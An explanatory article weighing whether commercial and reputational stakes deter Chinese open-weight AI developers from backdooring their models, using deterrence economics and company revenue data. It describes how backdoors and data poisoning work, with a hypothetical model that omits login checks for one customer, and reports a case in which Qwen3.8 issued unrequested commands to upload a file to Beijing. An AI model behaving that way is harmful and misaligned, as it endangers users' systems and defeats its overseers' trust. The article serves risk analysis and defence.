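# Commercial and reputational stakes as a deterrent against backdooring open-weight AI models

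## Open-weight models, backdoors and the companies under suspicion

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer usually does not release the training data. Several of the most widely used open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Some officials and researchers fear that such a model could contain a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that someone deliberately planted and that a particular input triggers. A common reply is that a company will not try this because, if caught, it would lose its users, its partners and much of its value.

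### What a download contains

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and computes what text should follow. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine this computation. Developers set the weights through training, which means running the model on an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its output. Nobody can reliably tell what a model will do in a given situation by inspecting its billions of weights.

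When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, build a product on it or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief on the Chinese developers, notes that both hobbyists and global firms can do this while keeping control of their data. Licenses limit what users can legally do with a model, and these limits loosened through 2025. Alibaba restricted some of its 2024 models to research, and DeepSeek's V3 license limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Their 2025 successors, Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, came under standard software licenses that allow nearly anything. Whatever the license, the developer has no practical way to recall a model once others have copies.

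A fully open-source model would include its training data and code as well as its weights. None of the Chinese models at the center of the debate goes that far, according to an August 2026 Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA, a business news site. Users therefore have the trained model but very little information about how it was made, which gives rise to the worry about hidden behavior.

Open-weight models cannot send users' data back to their developers on their own, although this is a common fear. The weights are numbers with no network connection. The user's software loads them, feeds in a prompt and controls where the resulting text goes. Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in the same Nikkei Asia article that if a company runs a Chinese open model on its own infrastructure, sending data back to Beijing "simply cannot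 happen."

That is right for a model that only returns text, but in an agent, surrounding software carries out the commands the model writes. If the output includes a command to upload a file, and the machine has an open internet connection, the file is uploaded. Miller's point about control still stands because the owner can prevent this by closing the connection or filtering the commands, but somebody has to take those precautions.

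Running a model offline also doesn't make its output safe. People act on what models write, and programmers in particular run model-written code on public-facing machines. A flaw in that code is just as exploitable if the model never had network access.

### Backdoor, trigger and payload

Suppose a software firm downloads a coding model and uses it to build web applications. In almost every application, the page that displays account records first checks that the visitor has logged in. But when the prompt mentions a particular customer, such as a power utility, the model omits that check and writes the rest of the code as well as usual. Anyone who knows the page's address can then read the utility's records.

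The utility's name is the trigger, the input that switches the backdoor on. The payload is what the model does in response, which here is to leave out the login check. This payload is narrow because it affects a single customer, whereas leaving out login checks for every user in a country would be a broad one. The attacker later gets in through the finished application, without the model sending anything out.

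The example is simple, but researchers take this type of backdoor seriously. Early in 2025, Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* drew on research into "sleeper agents" by the US company Anthropic. That research indicated that a developer could design a model to write secure code most of the time but insert subtle vulnerabilities for specific organizations or in specific contexts.

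A developer could plant a backdoor by mixing examples that pair the trigger with the payload into a far larger number of normal training examples, so that the model learns both. An outsider could attempt something similar by leaving material where the developer is likely to collect it for training. This is called data poisoning, and the developer may never learn of it.

Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, said in the Nikkei Asia article on KrASIA that a backdoor is "theoretically possible" but that current models struggle to retain conditional triggers reliably. Just Security stressed that a backdoor, once present, is extremely hard to detect or remove, and that attempts to train it away can leave it better hidden. The two claims are compatible, since Corso's concerns how reliably a trigger fires. An attacker who needs only one exploitable application out of several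 could tolerate a trigger that sometimes fails. Unreliability would matter more for a payload that had to work the first time.

The definition also contains the word "deliberately," and much of the later argument depends on it. If a model omits a login check for one customer because of an accident in its training data that nobody noticed, the omission is a training artifact rather than a backdoor. The code would be just as dangerous, and a user looking only at the code could not tell whether the omission was deliberate.

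### What the word does not cover

Public discussion of Chinese models often runs backdoors together with four other problems, each of which has its own remedy.

Censorship is the most familiar concern. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that a DeepSeek model, asked about Uyghur detention camps, claimed there was no evidence they existed. The San Francisco company CTGT then trained a second model on the outputs of DeepSeek's V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a China-related question and a similar one that did not mention China. The second model largely did not pick up the censorship, though CTGT tested only this one pair of models. Censorship of this kind can mislead people, but it happens in the open, since anyone who asks the question sees the answer.

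Ordinary bad code is not a backdoor, since every coding model makes security mistakes and makes them for all users. A model that writes weaker code for some users than for others is harder to classify, because the gap is a backdoor only if someone put it there on purpose. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote weaker code for a US defense contractor.

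The software that loads and runs a model can also have flaws. Just Security gives the example of remote code execution, in which an attacker makes a machine run commands of their choosing, and points to incidents involving PyTorch, a widely used programming library for AI. An engineer can find such a flaw by reading the code and fix it with a patch, but can't find behavior stored in the weights by reading code.

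The last of these issues is data collection by a hosted app, which accounts for a good part of the official concern. Text typed into DeepSeek's own app goes to DeepSeek's servers in China. In an order that took effect in July 2026 and became public in October, the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the department's reasons: DeepSeek's hosted service collects personal information and may fingerprint users, prompts may carry sensitive data to China, and Chinese law gives the state wide access to private companies' infrastructure. The department also cited security research that had found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. These are reasons to avoid the app, but a copy of the weights on an agency's own server raises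 none of these particular problems.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

DeepSeek is a privately owned startup in Hangzhou. It became world-famous in January 2025, when its R1 model, which reasons step by step before answering, matched leading American systems at a fraction of the price. R1's success caused the chipmaker Nvidia to lose more market value in one day than any US-listed company had before. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in August 2026. Meinhardt and colleagues group it with the smaller developers, which have tightly limited computing power and concentrate on a single flagship model.

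Alibaba is a technology giant with businesses in e-commerce and cloud computing. Its Qwen team was building models well before DeepSeek's breakthrough and publishes them in many sizes. Alibaba has released more than 460 open models, according to the Nikkei Asia article on KrASIA. The models are one of Alibaba's several businesses, and its large cloud operation has its own customers to keep.

Moonshot AI is one of the fast-growing Chinese startups that the local press calls "tigers." Its Kimi models are strong at coding and using software tools, and Western firms have built on them. Albergotti notes that the American coding company Cursor drew criticism in March 2026 for basing its Composer 2 model on Kimi 2.5.

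These three companies are mentioned most often, but more than a dozen Chinese organizations publish capable models, including Z.ai, Baidu and Tencent. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year before March 2026.

### The public record

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model. In July 2026 Albergotti wrote that officials feared backdoors that would extract information from unsuspecting users, but that there had never been solid evidence of them. Corso said the following month that he knew of no documented case. The Homeland Security order mentions the risk in a single sentence: the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." According to Bot Mutiny, the order's footnotes cite sources including DeepSeek's privacy policy, a congressional committee's report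 and an analysis of the iPhone app. The privacy policy and the app analysis concern the hosted service, and showing that a behavior was planted in the weights would require different evidence.

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on October 26, 2026, reports the closest thing to a discovered backdoor. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses and governments, competes with Qwen. It had asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule that detects malicious downloads, a defensive exercise from a Microsoft benchmark. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model issued commands to list the files in a temporary folder, check which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then issued commands to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket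 in Beijing and check whether the upload had worked. Its written reasoning had just ruled out using any tools. The upload failed because Cohere's test machine had no outside network access.

The case for a planted backdoor is thin, although the attempted upload looks bad and alarmed people for a day or so. The behavior occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a clean re-run of the same prompt produced a correct detection rule. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behavior was deliberate or left over from training. To look for a trigger, its staff supplied the beginning of a network command and let the model complete it, a technique called prefilling. At one step, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent. Critics objected that prefilling pushes a model toward the behavior under investigation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8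 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting. Cohere answered that the original attempt had happened without prefilling.

The researchers TechCrunch cited blamed messy training environments. Developers train agents inside simulated computers, and habits learned there can reappear where they make no sense. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said the company had seen its own models pick up strange habits the same way. Cohere then published its raw logs. After reading them, one initially skeptical reader concluded that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, and found no evidence that Alibaba had planted anything. Because the weights are public, others could also recreate the scenario themselves. Check Point's *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes 64 replays by that security firm. Alibaba had not commented by October 27, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*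 (2026).

The definition of a backdoor requires a trigger and intent, but no one has identified a trigger in this incident or found any sign of intent. The string would also have given Beijing no useful information, although an intruder might well send a worthless string first to test whether a route exists. On present evidence, a training artifact is the better explanation, but this is still an interpretation.

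The title of *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026), published in The Datatech Times the same month, mentions open-weight models in general but no Chinese developer. Security firms often build a backdoor themselves to show that a method works, so an announcement like this does not by itself show that any company planted one.

### Why a missing discovery is weak evidence

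How much comfort to take from an empty record depends on how likely the searches so far were to find something. Let *p* be the probability one gave to a backdoor before anyone looked, and *d* the probability that, if there were one, somebody would by now have found it and said so. After a search that turns up nothing, and assuming no false alarms, the probability of a backdoor falls to

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

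Suppose, purely for illustration, that the initial probability of a backdoor is 10 percent. If searches would have caught a backdoor nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 1 percent. If they would have caught it only one time in twenty, the probability falls only to about 9.5 percent.

For a narrow payload, *d* is probably small, because a tester has to hit on the trigger, which in the example above is one customer's name among millions of possible names. Just Security adds that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behavior, often misses vulnerabilities of this kind. A planted set of examples might stand out in the training data, but the developers keep that data private.

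At the Qwen incident's rate of one call in 100,000, a tester who sampled 10,000 calls would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing the behavior even once. That behavior was conspicuous because the command contained a Beijing address, whereas a login check missing from one customer's application looks like any other programming mistake. A reviewer who caught it would most likely fix it without telling anyone.

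The public record is some evidence against broad payloads. KIberblick put downloads of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at more than three million within about two months of its release, and a model that misbehaved for a large share of those users would soon have produced complaints that others could reproduce. The record doesn't include what intelligence agencies have found and kept secret, which could be proof of a backdoor or the results of a thorough search that found nothing.

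## The argument from self-interest, premise by premise

Testing cannot rule out a narrow payload, so anyone who wants to use these models needs some other reason to trust them. One possible reason is the developer's self-interest. The argument is that Alibaba or DeepSeek would not plant a backdoor, even with a good chance of hiding it, because getting caught would harm them far more than the backdoor could benefit them. This argument requires no knowledge of what is in the weights, and it applies equally to an American or a French developer.

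### The six premises

The argument sounds like a single thought, but it needs six things to be true:

1. The company has much to lose.
2. Somebody would probably find a backdoor.
3. People would recognize it as the company's deliberate act.
4. Customers would then leave.
5. Whoever bears the loss also makes the decision.
6. The company has not already suffered the loss.

Any of these can fail while the other five hold.

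There is decent evidence that foreign trust matters to these companies. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes Zixuan Li, director of product at the Chinese developer Z.ai, who said it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models." If a company has to open its models to win acceptance abroad, a backdoor in the weights would destroy much of that acceptance.

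The premise that a backdoor would be discovered is more doubtful. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), benchmark tests and informal inspection of the weights do not easily reveal a backdoor, and scanners that search the weights for one are promising but incomplete. A backdoor that fires in an agent may still be noticed through odd file changes, commands or outgoing traffic, but only if someone logs those events outside the agent's control and reads the logs.

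Finding a behavior also doesn't establish who is responsible for it. Even with public weights and raw logs, outsiders could neither prove nor rule out that Alibaba intended Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing. A company that had planted such a behavior deliberately would benefit from the same uncertainty.

Whether customers would leave depends partly on their alternatives. Pierre Baque, who runs the design-software company Neural Concept, said in the Nikkei Asia article on KrASIA that many Western manufacturers use Chinese open-weight models because they do not want to send critical data to Anthropic or OpenAI. Such a manufacturer would need to switch to another strong model that it can run in-house, and Baque complained that America had no open-weight models at the frontier.

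The argument assumes that whoever decides to plant a backdoor would bear the commercial damage. This premise is easy to overlook because it is usually true in ordinary business. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes a fictional scenario, set in 2028, in which it fails. Chinese intelligence operatives use a backdoor in AI coding agents to attack American infrastructure, the discovery sets off a crisis, and Chinese AI and software companies gain international market share. The commercial damage falls on those companies' competitors, so fear of it would not have deterred the people who planted the backdoor. The premise also fails if a state orders a company to cooperate, because the company then bears a loss that resulted from the state's decision.

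The marginal deterrent is the additional loss that planting a backdoor would bring, so it depends on the business a developer still has, not on companies that already avoid its models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in a post that the software developer Willison (2025) shared on his blog, wrote that people vastly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models are Chinese. Some of those companies understand that weights cannot send data back to their creators.

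### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument about Chinese developers. The closest is *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a post on the discussion forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. According to the post, businesses can deploy open-weight models from the American company Meta and the French company Mistral because of the "reputation and regulation of their creator," and because widespread use would expose certain vulnerabilities.

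That covers only having something to lose and the chance of discovery. The post was mainly a complaint about a draft definition of open-source AI that did not require developers to release their training data. It argued that nobody could trust models from small, unknown developers without seeing that data, and that only large companies could offer their reputation as a substitute for inspection. The mention of regulation makes the argument harder to extend to DeepSeek. A regulator that punishes a company for deceiving its customers strengthens the deterrent, but in China the regulator belongs to the same state that people suspect of wanting the backdoor.

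Defenders of Chinese models tend to argue on grounds other than the developer's self-interest. In October 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, advised companies to favor Western models for cybersecurity work. *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026), a reply in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted an unnamed expert who said that deployment, data isolation, access permissions and security management mattered more than where a developer is based. This is advice about containing a model, and it would be sound even if the developer were hostile.

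A forensic analysis of DeepSeek-R1 by the security firm HiddenLayer comes closer to direct evidence. It found no sign of country-specific backdoors or vulnerabilities, according to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*, but it covers only one model. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported that code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19 percent more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defense contractor. The difference may or may not have been intentional.

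Critics mostly treat the developer's incentives as irrelevant. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, stresses that Chinese models, although free and open-weight, come from companies subject to China's National Intelligence Law. The American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, in *America's Open-Model Paradox*, accuses no Chinese developer of planting anything, but points out that having the weights does not tell a user whether training embedded some rare, trigger-dependent behavior. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, found no public evidence that any state gives its developers a ready-made backdoor. He adds that whether anyone was forced to plant one hardly matters to someone defending a computer, because the mechanism exists and nobody can audit the weights. His company sells software that monitors what agents do, so his argument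 also promotes its product.

These objections are good reasons not to rely on self-interest alone, but they do not show that the incentive is weak. A buyer who cannot inspect a model still has to estimate the chance that someone tampered with it, and motive is relevant to that estimate.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese models should both have to pass safety tests to enter the US market. Regulators could withdraw a model if later testing exposed a flaw. The proposed tests cover cybersecurity, biological weapons and escape from human control, and a model with a narrow backdoor could pass them all. But a credible threat of withdrawal would add to what a company loses if somebody finds a backdoor, whether or not its customers would have left anyway.

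### Expected punishment

The standard theory of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to do better by it than by using their time and resources in another way. Let *Y* be the income from the offense, *f* the punishment expressed in money, *p* the chance of conviction, and *U* the satisfaction a person gets from a given amount of money. The expected satisfaction from offending is then

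*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

For someone who cares only about the average monetary outcome, this simplifies to *Y* − *pf*, and the offense pays if *Y* is larger than *pf*. A 3 percent chance of losing $10 billion then deters as much as a 30 percent chance of losing $1 billion.

People may not treat those two prospects as equal. Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. In the model, people behave this way if they like risk. Executives who like risk would fear a ruinous but unlikely loss less than multiplying its size by its probability suggests, while a cautious board would fear it more.

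Becker's single chance of conviction has to become two separate chances for a backdoor, since somebody can find the behavior without being able to show who meant it. Let *d* be the chance of discovery, and *a* the chance that, after discovery, investigators prove the company's intent. *L* is what the company loses if they prove it. *L0* is what it loses if they do not, which is more than nothing because some customers leave on suspicion. There are three possible outcomes:

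- Nobody finds the backdoor. This has probability 1 − *d* and costs the company nothing.
- Somebody finds it and investigators prove intent. This has probability *d* × *a* and costs *L*.
- Somebody finds it but intent remains unproved. This has probability *d* × (1 − *a*) and costs *L0*.

Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding up gives the expected loss:

*d* × [*a* × *L* + (1 − *a*) × *L0*].

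The company abstains if this exceeds *G*, its gain from planting the backdoor.

The numbers in this example are invented to make the arithmetic easy. A backdoor has a 0.3 chance of being discovered and, if it is discovered, a 0.5 chance of being proven intentional. Proven intent costs the company $10 billion, and unproven suspicion costs it $1 billion. The expected loss is 0.3 × (0.5 × $10 billion + 0.5 × $1 billion), or $1.65 billion, so a backdoor that gained the company $0.5 billion would not be worth planting.

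In this example the expected loss is 3.3 times the gain, so a moderate error in any one number would not change the decision. That margin may be too small if the chance of discovery is closer to one in a hundred.

The formula covers the first four premises, and customers leaving accounts for much of *L* and *L0*. Under the remaining two premises, a loss belongs in the formula only if it falls on whoever makes the decision and would not have happened anyway.

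The formula also treats the gain as money the company keeps even if the backdoor is discovered. If a sponsor pays only while the backdoor stays secret, the gain is smaller and the deterrent is stronger.

### Future profits as a bond

Becker had courts and fines in mind. No court is likely to fine Alibaba the full value of its reputation, so the punishment has to come from the market. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler worked out when market punishment is enough to deter cheating.

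In their model, buyers cannot judge a product's quality before they pay, and no court will enforce a promise about it, so the seller can cut quality once and keep the saving. Customers find out when they use the product and never buy from that seller again. The profit expected from future sales keeps the seller honest, if the price is far enough above cost to make those sales worth keeping. This profit works like a bond, a deposit that the seller forfeits by cheating.

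If being trusted is worth *m* dollars of extra profit each year, indefinitely, and the annual interest rate is *r*, the bond is worth *m*/*r* today. The $10 billion loss in the example corresponds to $1 billion a year at an interest rate of 10 percent. A company that expects to earn very little has a much smaller bond, even if many people use its models.

This is a problem for open-weight developers, because they give the product away. The profits that serve as a bond have to come from something else, such as hosted services, cloud computing or later models. A personal blog post, *Why Are All the Top Local AI Models Chinese?*, claims that a software developer can switch model providers by changing one line in a settings file, and that market share is therefore almost meaningless. This is one programmer's experience, and a firm that has tuned a model on its own data would find switching harder.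 Where switching is that easy, customers can punish a company very quickly, but competition leaves the company little future profit to lose.

Klein and Leffler also explain why sellers spend heavily on advertising, signs and other assets that would be worthless if the seller lost its good name. Buyers can see that cheating would waste that money. Releasing an expensive model for free may have a similar effect, because much of the return depends on people trusting the developer's next model. But the Chinese government can weaken the incentive to stay honest without any scandal. Uren mentions reports that Beijing is considering export controls on open-weight models. A company that expects such controls to cut off its foreign users has less reason to protect its reputation with them.

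The model assumes that cheated customers notice and that they tell everyone else at no cost. This is reasonable for bad food or shoddy furniture, because buyers notice the defects once they use the product. With a narrow backdoor, the victim may never learn of it, and nearly all other users get a product that works as promised. The bond therefore has to be discounted for the chance that the backdoor is never discovered or proven.

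### What a company would gain

A model developer has little use for a backdoor. Access to a power utility's customer records is valuable to a spy or a criminal, but it does not help Moonshot sell anything. A company could conceivably use a backdoor to spy on its competitors, but it would be risking its main product. For a company acting on its own, *G* is probably close to zero, so even a small expected loss is enough to deter it.

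The people who worry about Chinese models mostly have in mind a different company, one that a state rewards or forces to plant a backdoor. A reward raises the gain directly, and it need not be a payment traceable to the backdoor. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, argues that outsiders probably cannot fully estimate how financially independent the Chinese developers are of the state, or how far subsidies make them instruments of policy. A government that already supports a company could reward it by continuing that support. It could also cover part of the company's losses if the backdoor were discovered, which would lower *L* while the reward raised *G*.

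The argument is therefore strongest for a private company acting for private reasons, a case where hardly anyone needed it. It may still hold if a state offers the company a modest reward. In the invented example, the reward would have to exceed $1.65 billion for the argument to fail.

A deterred company also differs from one that is unable to do harm and from one whose staff would refuse on principle. Baque's claim that the Chinese "cannot spy on you through a model that you host" is about inability. If it also held for agents, users would not need to worry about spying, whatever the developer's motives. Engineers of good character would refuse to plant a backdoor even if it were profitable and undetectable, but outsiders cannot easily verify their character.

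All of these companies would release clean models today, so a clean record does not distinguish them. If a new technique made backdoors impossible to find, the principled engineers would still refuse to use it, but the deterred company would have lost its only reason to refuse.

### A company close to failure

The calculation assumes a decision-maker who thinks years ahead and estimates the odds correctly, and small departures from this can reverse the result. Suppose the company collects its $0.5 billion now and any discovery comes five years later. An owner who discounts future money at 10 percent a year values the expected loss of $1.65 billion at about $1.02 billion today, and so still has reason not to install the backdoor. At 30 percent a year, which is not absurd for an owner desperate for cash, the same loss is worth about $0.44 billion today, less than the company gains from the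 backdoor.

Overconfidence has the same effect, because people act on the odds they believe in. An executive who thinks the chance of discovery is 5 percent, when it is really 30, will estimate the expected loss at only $0.275 billion.

A company near bankruptcy is the hardest case for the argument. If it is likely to close before anyone finds the backdoor, it will probably never face the penalty. In the example, ignoring the delay, a company with less than about a 30 percent chance of surviving until the backdoor is found would do better to take the money. The owners of a limited company also cannot lose more than the company is worth. If that is $1 billion, the expected loss is at most 0.3 × $1 billion, or $0.3 billion, which is again less than the gain. And if the reward is a rescue, the company may survive only if it accepts.

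Klein and Leffler's theory leads to the same conclusion, since a seller with no future sales has no future profits to lose by cheating. Alibaba has shopping and cloud businesses to protect, so it fits the assumption of a far-sighted company much better than a startup that depends on its next funding round to survive.

One reply is that the founders and engineers of a failed company still want careers, and some might face prosecution abroad, so they would personally bear part of the loss. This could be a serious concern for them, but it is tiny compared with the billions in the example. Another reply is that a state would have no reason to recruit a failing company, because hardly anyone would be using its models. That would be convincing if the models were expensive, but a company that gives its models away can have millions of users and still run out of money. The copies they have downloaded,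 and any backdoor inside them, keep working after the company closes.

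## What the developers would lose

A company that gives its model away could lose a million downloads without losing any money. The damage from a backdoor scandal would depend on where the company's money comes from and how much of it relies on foreigners trusting the company.

### How a free model earns money

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, likens the Chinese developers to the early consumer internet companies. Google gave away email and Facebook gave away a social network in exchange for users' data and attention. The comparison doesn't fully hold, because someone who runs Qwen on a private server gives Alibaba neither.

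Developers of open-weight models earn money mostly from customers who would rather not run the models themselves. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Analysts cited in *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon*, an August Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, expect few customers to run it on their own machines because of the computing cost. The usual alternative is an API, which lets a customer's software send text to a model on someone else's servers. The customer pays by the amount of text processed. Moonshot sells API access to its models, but any cloud company can download the same weights and sell the same service, and under a fully permissive license it owes the developer nothing.

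Moonshot is trying to earn revenue from other companies that host its K3 model. 杨 (2026), in *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, writes that the K3 license requires a separate agreement with any company that hosts the model commercially and takes in more than $20 million over 12 months. In August Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of what they earn from K3 services. The talks were at an early stage, and the parties had not settled how to audit usage. Alibaba was seeking similar deals with major users of its own new model.

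Revenue-sharing licenses strengthen the deterrent. Under the older terms, a developer usually lost no money when a foreign company stopped using its model. Revenue sharing would give Moonshot a large foreign income that three or four cautious American corporations could cut off.

Alibaba can also earn money from Qwen indirectly, by renting out the computers it runs on and selling software built around it. Yicai Global's *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*, an opinion piece, argues that Chinese developers in general make their money from such related services. It mentions QwenWork, Alibaba's platform for AI agents, which now has an international edition.

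Popularity also has indirect benefits. It helps a developer raise money and probably helps it hire researchers, who like to work on models that other people use. It also encourages outsiders to build tools for the model. The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025) notes that Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, released a tool for customizing open models that supported eight versions of Qwen. Programmers who have such a tool have one more reason to choose Qwen.

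At the end of 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues considered the long-term viability of these strategies uncertain. Revenue has since grown very fast, but the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China wrote in a joint report in November 2026 that the leading Chinese developers were still sustaining heavy losses, with state support.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026. It then raised more than $7 billion, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share, and the top outside backers were the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. A second round followed in October. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* cites foreign media reports that the round raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), 27 percent of it from state capital, at a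 valuation of 615.5 billion yuan (about $92 billion).

DeepSeek's revenue is much smaller. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports that the annualized figure, which projects recent sales over a full year, had more than doubled within a few months, helped by a price increase. DeepSeek does not appear to have published what share of its revenue comes from abroad. Yicai Global names the American search company Perplexity as a user and says Lindy, another American software company, switched from Anthropic to DeepSeek in June. Either company could run DeepSeek's weights without paying DeepSeek.

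Moonshot was raising money at a valuation of $50 billion in September. Its annual recurring revenue, a projection based on continuing sales, passed $1 billion in August, up from $300 million in June, and it was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year. *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026) reports that API access made up more than 70 percent of revenue in June. It also quotes a Moonshot executive as saying that the number of paying users overseas had grown by 400 percent and that the company's products had reached more than 200 countries and regions. The foreign share is hard to estimate from a growth rate without a starting number, and could still be a tenth or well over half.

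Other evidence suggests that foreign customers matter a great deal to Moonshot. It was negotiating with three American cloud companies and had already signed similar agreements with some smaller platforms. It has also filed confidentially to sell shares in Hong Kong and hopes to raise $3 billion, working with banks that include Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Ruberry's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026) attributes Moonshot's interest in a second listing partly to a need for cash.

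At these prices investors are paying about 50 times annualized revenue for Moonshot and about 90 times for DeepSeek. Nearly all of the value therefore depends on forecasts of future sales, which a scandal could change overnight. Forecasts can also change without a scandal. *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) put the listed developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, at $80 billion in June. By early September its market value was $66 billion. An executive who has watched a competitor lose $14 billion in a summer, with no backdoor involved, may find a small chance of a similar loss less frightening than its size suggests.

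Zhipu is also on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts what American companies can sell to it. The listing does not stop Americans from using Zhipu's models, so it does much less harm than losing foreign customers would. Still, investors will evidently pay a great deal for a Chinese developer that the US government distrusts.

### Alibaba

Alibaba earns most of its money from shopping and cloud computing in China, and would continue to do so even if foreign users abandoned Qwen. But of the three companies, it has the most widely adopted open models. Fedasiuk notes that Singapore's national AI program chose to build on Qwen. Thomson Reuters built its own model on Qwen at a reported cost of $40 million, according to Yicai Global, and Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service.

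None of this shows how much Alibaba earns from Qwen abroad. Thomson Reuters' model reportedly cost $40 million to build, but Alibaba may have received none of that money. A scandal could also hurt Alibaba's cloud business, however, because a foreign company that no longer trusted Alibaba's weights would hardly want to keep its data on Alibaba's servers.

### What the adoption figures count

The Chinese share of 41 percent over a year is a share of Hugging Face downloads, which are a poor guide to the number of users and a worse one to revenue. An automated system may download the same model every time it restarts, while a company that downloads a model once can serve millions of people with it. Totals also depend on what is counted. Fedasiuk put the Qwen family's downloads at more than 700 million in April 2026, whereas KrASIA reported in August that Alibaba's open models had passed three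 billion. The two figures probably don't cover the same models and sites.

OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach hundreds of competing models through a single connection, records how much traffic each one gets. DeepSeek had 27 percent of that traffic in August, more than any other developer. The newsletter Memorandum reports that Chinese open models rose from almost nothing in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent of all queries in some weeks. These figures cover only OpenRouter, whose customers can compare prices and switch easily. They exclude people who use ChatGPT directly, companies with their own contracts, and everyone who runs a model on their own hardware. Some queries to DeepSeek models may also go to independent hosts, which receive the payment even though the queries count toward DeepSeek's share.

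Memorandum also relays an estimate from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. If an American startup pitching to investors uses open-weight models in its product, he put the chance that they are Chinese at about 80 percent. The estimate does not cover startups that use closed models.

All three measures show that many people outside China use Chinese models, so an attacker could reach many targets through them. The measures are much weaker evidence that the developers have a lot of foreign income to lose.

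### Customers who do not pay, and customers who do not know

The best information about American users comes from the House committees, which obtained documents and briefings from three companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarizes the findings. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and spent at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each.

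Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything. If Airbnb dropped Qwen, Alibaba would lose a famous user to mention to other customers, but no sales to Airbnb. It might well lose business elsewhere from the embarrassment, particularly if other companies had adopted Qwen because Airbnb did.

Another problem is that customers may not know which model they are using. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built Composer 2 on Kimi but sold it under its own name, and the origin became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, a Cursor customer who had decided to avoid Chinese models could have been using one every day.

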